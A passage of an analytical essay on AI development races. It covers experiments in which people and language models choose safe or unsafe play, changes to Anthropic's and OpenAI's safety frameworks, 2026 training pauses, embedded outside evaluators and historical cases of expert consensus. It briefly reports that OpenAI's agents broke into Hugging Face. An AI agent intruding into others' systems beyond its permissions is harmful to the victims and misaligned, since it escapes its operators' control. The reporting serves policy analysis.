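Two players who are always safe earn 59 units each at every level of risk. At 60 percent risk, the model predicts a race to the bottom, where nearly everyone is unsafe and earns less than half of what they could. People did better than the model predicts at 60 percent but much worse at 90 percent, because more than half of their choices were still unsafe. The researchers could make the model fit people's behaviour only by adding a lot of randomness to it.

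Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would be safer at 90 percent than at 60, and that their attitude to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would affect how often they were unsafe in the race. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then added the 10 percent group, whose players were unsafe somewhat more often. But that group played later than the others, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. After adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the researchers found no clear difference between any of the three groups.

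### What players responded to

The researchers then looked for other patterns in the data. They had not committed to these exploratory analyses in advance, so the results are more likely to be due to chance.

The clearest pattern is that people imitated their rivals. In one analysis, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of a player's own unsafe move in the next round by about 2.3, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 70 percent. In another analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more unsafe than others throughout, the effect was roughly half as strong and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore reflect differences between pairs, although a pair could also have become unsafe because its members imitated each other early on.

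The effect named in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. This result was barely significant in one of the two full analyses and not significant in the other. Among players who had just made an unsafe move, the estimated effect was reversed, and those who were ahead were more likely to make another. Simpler analyses that did not separate these cases showed no clear effect of position.

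Even if the effect is real, fear of losing may not explain it. A player who was certain to lose could collect the extra 1.4 units per round for unsafe play at no risk, since only winners could suffer a setback. The experiment can't distinguish players who were trying to catch up from players who had nothing to lose. A company that falls behind in AI still has something to lose if the danger is a catastrophe that harms everyone, because it would suffer the consequences whether it won or lost.

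People who were unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to be unsafe later. This effect was just short of statistical significance once the analysis included the previous round's moves and the players' positions.

The experiment does not measure how much competition itself reduces safety, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group playing alone for the same prize. Participants were also anonymous strangers with a few pounds at stake, while executives have lawyers, employees and reputations to consider. The experiment does suggest that people's safety choices depend less on the size of a private risk, and more on what their rival has just done, than most of the racing models assume. If companies behave the same way, one company's visible carelessness or care could spread to others even if nobody's estimate of the danger had changed.

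### The same race played by language models

Pham and colleagues, including both researchers from the first experiment, had language models play the same game against copies of themselves. The table shows how often each player was unsafe in the first five rounds, averaged over the three levels of risk.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
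| GPT-5.4 nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

A seventh model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. GPT-5.4 nano was unsafe about as often as people were, but it behaved differently. In an analysis of what predicted each player's next move, the rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and 7 percent for GPT-5.4 nano.

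Most of the models also played in much less varied ways than people. A computer analysis sorted the first five rounds into 11 common patterns of play, and people used all of them. Claude Opus 5 used only two, and GPT-5 nano used one of three patterns in 95 percent of cases.

The models responded to risk differently. GPT-5 nano made unsafe moves 12 to 15 percent of the time at every level of maximum risk. Gemini 3 Flash always made unsafe moves at the lowest level, 10 percent, but did so 72 percent of the time at the middle level and 54 percent at the highest. Claude Opus 5 almost always made unsafe moves at the lowest level and almost never at the highest, which is close to the policy that would maximize two players' combined earnings.

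These results do not show that a model has a stable attitude to risk. The researchers also added a description of the company's executive to the instructions, at six levels from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Going from the most cautious description to the most risk-taking one raised the rate of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, willingness to take risks in the gambling task had almost no relation to how they played the race.

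It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this in detail on only one, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven they compared with people. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 37 percent about the current state of the race and 17 percent about expected earnings. Its choices also sometimes changed when the researchers described the same game with a different story. Stronger models may well do better, but without the same test nobody can tell whether a model that chose cautiously was weighing the risk or only reacting to the word "unsafe".

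Pham and colleagues also ran races between three, four and five copies of a model. GPT-5 nano was unsafe in 16, 27 and 22 percent of its moves, and GPT-5.4 nano in 84, 87 and 84 percent. The theoretical models generally predict that more competitors make a race less safe, but neither model's unsafe moves increased steadily with the number of players. This is a poor test of the prediction, because adding players also changed the payments in each round.

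The study therefore provides little evidence about how AI companies behave. It is more useful as a warning to anyone who uses language models in place of companies or governments in a simulated race. With these seven models, a researcher could get a mostly safe or mostly unsafe race by choosing a different model or rewriting one sentence of the instructions.

### What Anthropic promises if rivals are careless

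Several leading AI companies publish frameworks that describe which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards they will use. These frameworks are largely voluntary, and each company can rewrite its own. They are useful evidence because they record how a company expects competition to affect it.

The March 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included a pledge to stop training in some circumstances. If a model became dangerous enough to need the theft protections of the ASL-3 Security Standard, and Anthropic had not yet implemented them, it would not train other models of equal or greater capability. If a model in training turned out to be that capable, Anthropic promised that "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". The standard aimed to stop criminals, terrorists and corporate spies from stealing a model,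 but not state hackers who singled out the company.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, replaced this approach. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful companies paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic was using the familiar argument about racing to explain why it was withdrawing a promise. It changed the policy because it expected this pressure, though it says the situation had not yet arisen.

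An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations involving rivals. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic originally defined as those able to compress two years of AI progress into one. The fourth row of the table covers a situation the appendix leaves out.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| There is clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
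| There is strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that case | Delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| A rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A rival is close behind and careless | None |

The first commitment follows the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can be careful while it is far ahead. The second matches how a player behaves in a trust dilemma, holding back if the others do. Neither commitment covers the case in which the theory predicts the most danger. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, so the two commitments may rarely take effect even when rivals are careful.

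Since April 2026 the policy has partly addressed the missing case by saying that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in situations that the appendix does not cover. The wording remains in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. This is much weaker than a promise to pause, and the company described the April changes as mostly clarifications.

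Version 3.0 also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because rivals' models are already dangerous, the report must compare Anthropic's safeguards with theirs and explain how the comparison affected the decision. If the danger from rivals' models is a major reason for the decision, the board of directors and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must both approve the report. Anthropic can still follow a careless rival under these rules, but it is harder to do so quietly.

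Outside observers disagreed about how serious the change was. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, call it the most significant update to the policy so far. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. He thinks one newspaper's explanation, that competitive pressure led to the change, is oversimplified but not wrong.

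A company might weaken a promise for reasons other than competition. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its standard for protecting its models from theft to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. It said the models of the time did not justify the protection, and it did not mention rivals. An outsider can't easily tell whether such a change reflects a better understanding of the danger or a wish to avoid an expensive requirement.

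### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI updated it in April 2025, it announced that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Before doing so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the change to its requirements, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

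The third condition is easiest to meet when the rival has done the most damage. If a rival has already released a system that helps amateurs make a biological weapon, a second such system adds less danger than the first did. Anthropic's policy allows a similar argument about marginal risk. Each company's contribution can look small by this measure even when the total danger is large, which is why competitors in the models do too little about a risk they share.

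The fourth condition limits how far OpenAI could lower its safeguards, since it would have to remain more careful than the rival it was responding to. If every company followed this clause, none could be the first to lower its safeguards. The clause would only spread carelessness that began elsewhere. One strategy in the evolutionary model is similar. A player using it plays safe in the first round and then copies the rival's last move. Two players who use it stay safe for the whole race, but a player using it against a rival who is always unsafe soon becomes unsafe too.

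OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, so outsiders should be able to see if it uses the clause. In a later announcement, OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and introduced a separate document on how it meets legal requirements, including a California law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A company can rewrite a voluntary framework when a rival cuts corners, but it must still obey the law.

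These clauses are evidence that both companies expect to face pressure to lower their standards and want to be free to respond to it. They are weaker evidence of what the companies will do, since a company might never use its escape clause, or might abandon a strict promise once keeping it would hurt its business.

### Holding back in 2026

Both companies did hold back in 2026. OpenAI paused training in August and again in September, and shelved the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic paused some of its higher-risk training, and in November it announced that it was delaying its next model by at least six weeks.

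These decisions contradict the strict claim that no company can slow down alone, even for a few weeks. In its written policy, Anthropic firmly commits to delaying only in particular situations involving rivals, but it was evidently willing to delay without a rule that also bound them.

This evidence fits the models of racing better than it fits the slogan. Developers in those models can still take some precautions while they race, but fewer than they would without rivals. A company that pauses for six weeks could still be moving far faster than it would under a common rule. Testing that would require estimating how long the company would have waited without competitors, which nobody outside the companies can do.

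It is also doubtful that either company was acting alone. OpenAI had recently had delays when Anthropic announced the delay to its next model, so Anthropic risked less by waiting than if OpenAI had been moving at full speed. The two companies may have influenced each other, as the players in the experiment seemed to do, or they may have run into similar problems at about the same time. Their actions look the same in either case, but only influence would show that one company's restraint encourages another's.

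The pauses also don't show that either company put the public's safety ahead of its own interests. A company has a selfish reason to stop and fix the problem if it can't control a system during training or protect it from thieves, because it could lose its most valuable asset. Stopping could also limit its legal liability, since it would be in a worse position if it continued after finding a serious fault and the fault later hurt someone. Reputation could matter as well, because business customers avoid suppliers they consider unsafe. The reaction to Anthropic's new policy showed that the company suffers when people think it has become less careful.

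These explanations lead to different predictions. If security was the main reason, a company should resume work as soon as it has fixed the weakness, even if broader questions about the model remain open. If liability was the main reason, restraint should be strongest where courts and regulators have power to act, and weaker for models that a company uses only internally. A company concerned about its reputation would publicise its pauses and give less attention to safety work that outsiders cannot see. If the aim was to prevent a catastrophe, a company should sometimes hold back even when nothing has visibly gone wrong and no customer or regulator has complained.

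How far a company's restraint can be relied on depends partly on the reason for it. Fear of theft, lawsuits and lost customers can make a company careful about harms it would suffer itself, even in a close race. In the experiment, a higher maximum risk did little to discourage unsafe play, even though all the harm fell on the player who caused it. Companies probably take risks to themselves more seriously than people playing for £2 do, but these motives are weaker when a disaster would mostly harm people outside the company.

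It is also hard to judge from the public record how common restraint is, because companies have good reasons to announce a pause but none to announce that they shortened safety tests to match a rival. Policy revisions are an exception, since both the old and new versions are public. The best-documented revision of 2026 reduced the number of unconditional promises.

A more demanding test would be for a company to keep a finished, profitable model off the market for months while a rival sold one just as good. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer to this than a pause in training does, because OpenAI gave up sales of a particular product. But it could still sell its existing models, so it lost only the extra revenue the new one would have brought in.

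## Whether scientific and ethical consensus changes developers' choices

Companies have their own reasons to hold back, such as fear of theft, lawsuits and lost customers. Expert consensus could give them further reasons, but some kinds of consensus affect developers more than others.

### What experts can agree about

Experts can agree that a risk exists. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People who put that risk at 1 percent and at 50 percent could both sign, and signing did not require them to change anything about their work.

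Agreement on the size of the risk would be more useful, because in most models of racing the best choice depends on how large the risk is. Surveys show that AI researchers are far from agreeing on this.

Experts might instead agree on what counts as safe enough. This creates a safety norm, a shared expectation about what a developer must do before it builds or releases a system. For example, the norm might be that nobody releases a model until an outside team has spent four weeks trying and failing to get past its safeguards. A manager then knows what to do, a rival can see whether the company did it, and a court can ask why if it didn't. This kind of agreement probably changes conduct the most, because it gives companies and governments a specific requirement to meet. However, a company can comply and still cause a disaster that nobody thought to test for.

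People can easily agree on an ethical principle such as "humans should stay in control of AI" because it leaves open what control requires. A company whose AI writes nearly all its code can claim that people are in control as long as an engineer approves each change.

There is little agreement on what counts as "safe enough" for frontier AI. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that companies and outside evaluators say current tests are far from sufficient to ensure that AI systems behave as intended. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, said test results reveal little about how systems behave outside the test settings.

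Even with a written safety threshold, two parties can agree on how dangerous a model is but disagree on whether it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

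### How agreement could reach a developer

A developer who accepts the expert consensus still has to worry about a rival who doesn't, but the consensus could affect the developer's choice in several ways.

One way scientific and ethical consensus can change developers' choices is by leading governments to see a catastrophe as worse, which can make a joint pause stable. Roussel and colleagues think this shift is happening, and cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group that ran the poll, though the paper reports that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated it. A bigger problem is that polls measure what citizens believe, while the decision to race depends on a few leaders, and Trump has rejected a slowdown despite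 such polls.

Expert agreement can also give governments grounds for a common rule. American regulatory agencies usually have to defend their evidence in court, and a scientific report supplies some of it. Companies may need the government's help even when they agree with each other, because competitors who jointly limit production can break antitrust law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from testing jointly or sharing safety information, even where this clearly helps. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that the law might also prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic had suggested the same month.

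Staff can refuse to do work they consider unethical. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. In February 2025 it dropped the promise, citing global competition for leadership in AI. The staff's shared objection had changed Google's conduct for several years, but the Pentagon found other contractors to do the work.

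Courts and insurers can make it expensive for companies to ignore an expert standard. In 1932, an American court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court ruled that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If a list of AI safeguards became widely accepted, courts could similarly hold companies liable for harm caused by ignoring it, and insurers could charge those companies more. Liability and higher premiums would restrain companies but not rival states.

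Agreement across borders could also make a rival's restraint more believable. If Chinese scientists warn their own government about superintelligence, American officials have some reason to think that China might stop trying to build it. But a statement proves little by itself. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a player who intends to break a promise may still benefit from being believed. Even a state determined to race would want its rival to think it was about to pause, because it would gain more from racing if the rival paused. Actions that would set back a state that was racing, such as letting inspectors in, are better evidence.

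### When belief in danger speeds a race

A warning that a technology is dangerous usually also implies that it is powerful. In 1939, Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible and hinted that Germany was interested. His letter, drafted largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, helped to start the American atomic bomb programme.

Fear that others will develop AI carelessly has also led people to start more AI companies. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. They co-founded OpenAI that year. Several OpenAI employees later left, partly over safety, and started Anthropic. In March 2023, Musk signed a call for a pause, and in July he announced his own AI company, xAI.

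The effect of agreeing that AI is dangerous depends on where people think the danger comes from. If they think nobody knows how to control superintelligence, they expect disaster whoever builds it, so everyone has a reason to stop. If they fear a careless or hostile builder, they have a reason to build it first, as does a state in Tan's model that trusts itself more than its rival. Amodei holds both beliefs, since he calls building AI too fast reckless but also fears leaving it to authoritarian states. Agreement that AI is dangerous therefore encourages restraint less than agreement that no developer, however careful, yet knows how to make superintelligence safe.

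### Ozone, gene splicing and germ warfare

The best-known account of how experts change what states do is the political scientist Peter Haas's *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992). It describes networks of professionals who share values, beliefs about causes, ways of testing claims and a policy they want. Governments turn to these experts for advice when they are uncertain what to do. The experts gain lasting influence if they then take posts in ministries and international bodies, where they can define the national interest. On this account, expert agreement affects policy through institutions, so a public letter has much less influence than a post in the right agency.

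Haas's examples include the protection of the ozone layer. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet explained the newly discovered ozone hole over Antarctica, so the negotiators set it aside and acted before scientific agreement was complete.

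DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, is the clearest case of science changing a company's decision. In early March 1988, its chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making them. Later that month, after an expert panel reported that ozone was declining over much of the northern hemisphere, the company announced that it would phase them out. But the Montreal Protocol was about to limit its competitors as well, DuPont had substitutes in development, and CFCs brought in only a small part of its revenue.

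The treaty also banned imports of CFCs from countries outside it, so a country that stayed out would lose markets. The United States had little to lose by acting first. Official estimates reproduced in Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) put the country's costs from the controls at about $21 billion and its benefits at about $1.4 trillion, mainly from fewer skin cancer deaths, even if no other country followed. Restricting AI is harder in nearly every respect. No substitute offers the benefits of more capable AI without its dangers, frontier models are the main business of several developers, and a state that stops alone is still exposed to its rival's systems.

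The moratorium on some genetic engineering experiments is a closer parallel, because scientists stopped before anything had gone wrong. In 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, and researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the suspected hazard, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside. The US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into guidelines in 1976 and required its grant recipients to follow them.

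The Asilomar scientists agreed on what was safe enough, which gave every laboratory a standard to follow. It also helped that most of the researchers depended on public money, the delay lasted only months, and the biotechnology industry had barely begun. Frontier AI companies don't depend on grants, so no funder can hold them to such a standard.

The organisers at Asilomar left germ warfare off the agenda because governments had supposedly dealt with it in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned the weapons and declared their use "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". The Soviet Union was one of the three states that drafted and looked after the treaty. Within two years of signing, it began greatly expanding its secret programme, partly under the cover of a civilian agency, Biopreparat. An anthrax leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in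 1979. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the leak until 1992.

Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), describe how prominent biologists lobbied to expand the programme, and how Soviet officials assumed that the United States was cheating too. The ethical norm led the state to keep the programme secret but did not stop it. The treaty had no inspections, and a weapons laboratory could pass for a vaccine institute. Frontier AI requires data centres that are much harder to hide, although an outsider can't tell from the building what is running inside. But restraint should have been easier in the Soviet case than in AI, because germ weapons had no commercial value and a state gave up little by really stopping.

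### Warnings from 2023 to early 2026

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter that called for all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and for governments to step in if they did not. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No leading developer announced a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, so it may have done what the letter asked for a time without agreeing to it.

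The extinction statement followed in May. It included no request to developers, which helps explain why their chief executives could sign it. That July, seven companies made voluntary promises to the White House on testing and security. The statement may have made those promises easier to obtain, but the companies made them at the government's request.

Chinese and Western scientists began a separate series of meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist, proposed a list of red lines. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. No developer adopted the whole list. Some company frameworks cover similar abilities, but Anthropic's already did in 2023, so the Beijing proposal was not the source.

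The Beijing line on self-improvement also shows how much an agreed principle can permit. METR studied Anthropic in 2026 and found that development was going roughly twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that human researchers remained in control and used the models as assistants. That probably keeps Anthropic within the Beijing line, although development at this speed worries many of the people who drew it.

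The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 set out research priorities for assessing risk, building trustworthy AI systems and controlling them after deployment, but did not call for anyone to slow down. Its more than 100 contributors came from 11 countries and included researchers from leading American companies and Chinese universities. Rivals can agree on such an agenda because each benefits if anyone solves the problems.

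In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely. Signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign, and development continued. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that an American halt would give China an enormous advantage, and pointed to Alibaba's plans to spend more than $53 billion.

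The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped write, came out in February. It reviews the evidence and deliberately makes no policy recommendations for developers to accept or refuse. Later that month, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training under certain conditions. The two events have no obvious connection, but together they suggest that a careful summary of the risks did little to offset competitive pressure.

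### Pacing the frontier

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies expressed concern in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that automated research could accelerate AI beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development. The employees included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

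The letter asked for the means to slow down later, rather than for a slowdown now, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this distinction was essential to its support. People could sign without believing that the time to slow down had come, or taking a position on how bad the worst case was. The wording gained signatures, but it asked the companies for nothing immediate. According to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, OpenAI replied that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", while Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools.

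The statement appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the software company Hugging Face. The hack may have encouraged people to sign, but the concern predates it. The text is about automated research, and Metz and Ghaffary note in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that in June Anthropic had already suggested a way to slow or pause AI.

On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and argued for slowing down now. Under his plan, companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders confirm that they have. He committed Anthropic to the first step, which is to give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them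 to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks but, unlike those supervisors, the evaluators have no legal powers. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes his June proposal for an agency able to block dangerous models, which was closer to bank supervision.

Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. Leaders of Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI also supported the call to slow down, while Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it.

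Supporting a slowdown did not mean one was happening. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models on well-defined tasks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR's comparison covers a whole year, so it can't show whether Anthropic slowed down after September. The company's announced delay of at least six weeks in November is better evidence that it took some action.

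### What became of the embedded evaluators

Anthropic's first choice of outside evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company with which it already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter from evaluators who argued that nobody should assess a company with which they have other significant business. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic then admitted six METR employees on much stronger terms. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets.

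OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The terms are narrower, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Company hardware, office space and internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged files or model architecture | Material selected for each assessment, and no access to the internal messaging system |
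| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Specific questions, such as misbehaviour in one large training run |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings. It can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly | OpenAI can redact confidential information. Transluce cannot publish results on models used only internally |

Apollo's team of six may stay for four months but can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, the main job Amodei had described.

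In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI said that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to other staff. Those are fair points about a pilot, but the pilot still doesn't provide the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Mother Jones objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that an independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what assessors examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support the criticism.

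Better access does not guarantee that the public learns much. METR's study of Anthropic's speed was separate from the embedding arrangement, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that revealing what drives the acceleration would help others go faster. Competition therefore limits transparency even when a company wants outsiders to check its work, because the evidence that would convince them would also help its rivals.

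According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the six signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and will aim to have independent board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027.

### How divided experts remain

The largest survey of AI researchers dates from late 2023, before the incidents that alarmed Amodei. Of more than 2,700 respondents, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. The median estimate was about 5 percent.

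Smaller surveys from 2025 found broad concern but little support for stopping. In Severin Field's *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 78 percent of 111 experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But in an Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence survey of 475 people, mostly researchers, about 70 percent opposed halting work on AGI until it could be fully controlled. The condition in the Statement on Superintelligence, broad agreement that superintelligence can be developed safely, is clearly unmet, but researchers have not agreed that work should stop until it is met.

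The employees' statement is hard to interpret for the same reason. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, guessed in a post quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the nearly 1,400 people who had signed by then made up 8 to 10 percent of frontier laboratory staff. That is a lot of people to sign a public statement about their own industry, but nobody knows how many of those who didn't sign disagreed, feared for their jobs or never saw it.

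The public seems more cautious than researchers. In one 2023 poll, about 60 percent of Americans surveyed supported the proposed six-month pause. But supporting a pause in a survey requires no sacrifice, and respondents may not be willing to vote on the issue or accept a Chinese lead in exchange.

### Whom a slowdown would protect

Critics suspect that companies ask for limits to protect their own position. A columnist made this charge against Amodei in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to obtain rules that act as an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

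The suspicion has a basis in models of racing. In Gan's model, the shared rule that makes takeoff safest also maximizes the companies' combined profits. An agreement to slow down can therefore protect the public while working like a cartel, so evidence that it benefits the companies doesn't settle whether it is justified.

The design of a rule matters more than the motives of those who propose it. Testing requirements with a high fixed cost favour companies that can afford them. According to Lawfare, Anthropic says that it tries to exempt smaller companies, and that two state laws it supported apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Startups reply that they still face compliance costs despite the exemptions. Limiting how fast the most capable models improve would mostly restrain the leading developers and let others catch up, but banning any model better than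 today's best would preserve the leaders' position.

### What moved the companies

Amodei and Altman both signed the extinction statement in 2023, but their companies went on building more capable models as fast as before. By September 2026 both wanted to slow down. Amodei wrote that AI's growing role in building AI and the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him. He did not cite wider agreement among scientists as a reason. On this rough comparison, incidents and visible acceleration best explain the timing.

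Earlier agreement seems to have shaped the response. Employees had already made the case for pacing when Amodei adopted the term, and METR already existed and could send people. Similarly, governments had signed a framework treaty on ozone in March 1985, two months before British scientists reported the Antarctic hole. Experts who have a proposal ready can influence what happens after a shock, even if they could not persuade anyone before it.

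Staff pressure had mixed results. The Hugging Face attack contributed to a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which drew lawmakers' attention shortly before Amodei's essay. OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers about three weeks after Altman's pledge, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the researchers called this a pretext and warned of a chilling effect on colleagues. Employees could not hold OpenAI to Altman's full pledge, and the agreements the company signed in November fell short of it.

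Commercial and legal motives are consistent with what happened to the pledges. Six evaluators with desks and laptops don't slow development much, and they reassure customers and investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. OpenAI linked its programme to the White House accord, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that California sued the company the same week over what the state called a loss of control. Both companies moved most readily on measures that barely slowed them. If a developer with no embarrassing incident of its own admitted evaluators on the terms METR received, that would be stronger evidence that agreement alone can change conduct.

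## What shared safety rules exist between states

Governments, like companies, have agreed most readily to measures that barely slow them down. The United States and China have promised to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, and have made general statements about human control. No agreement between them limits how capable an AI system may become or specifies how much testing it must undergo.

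### What a shared norm could do

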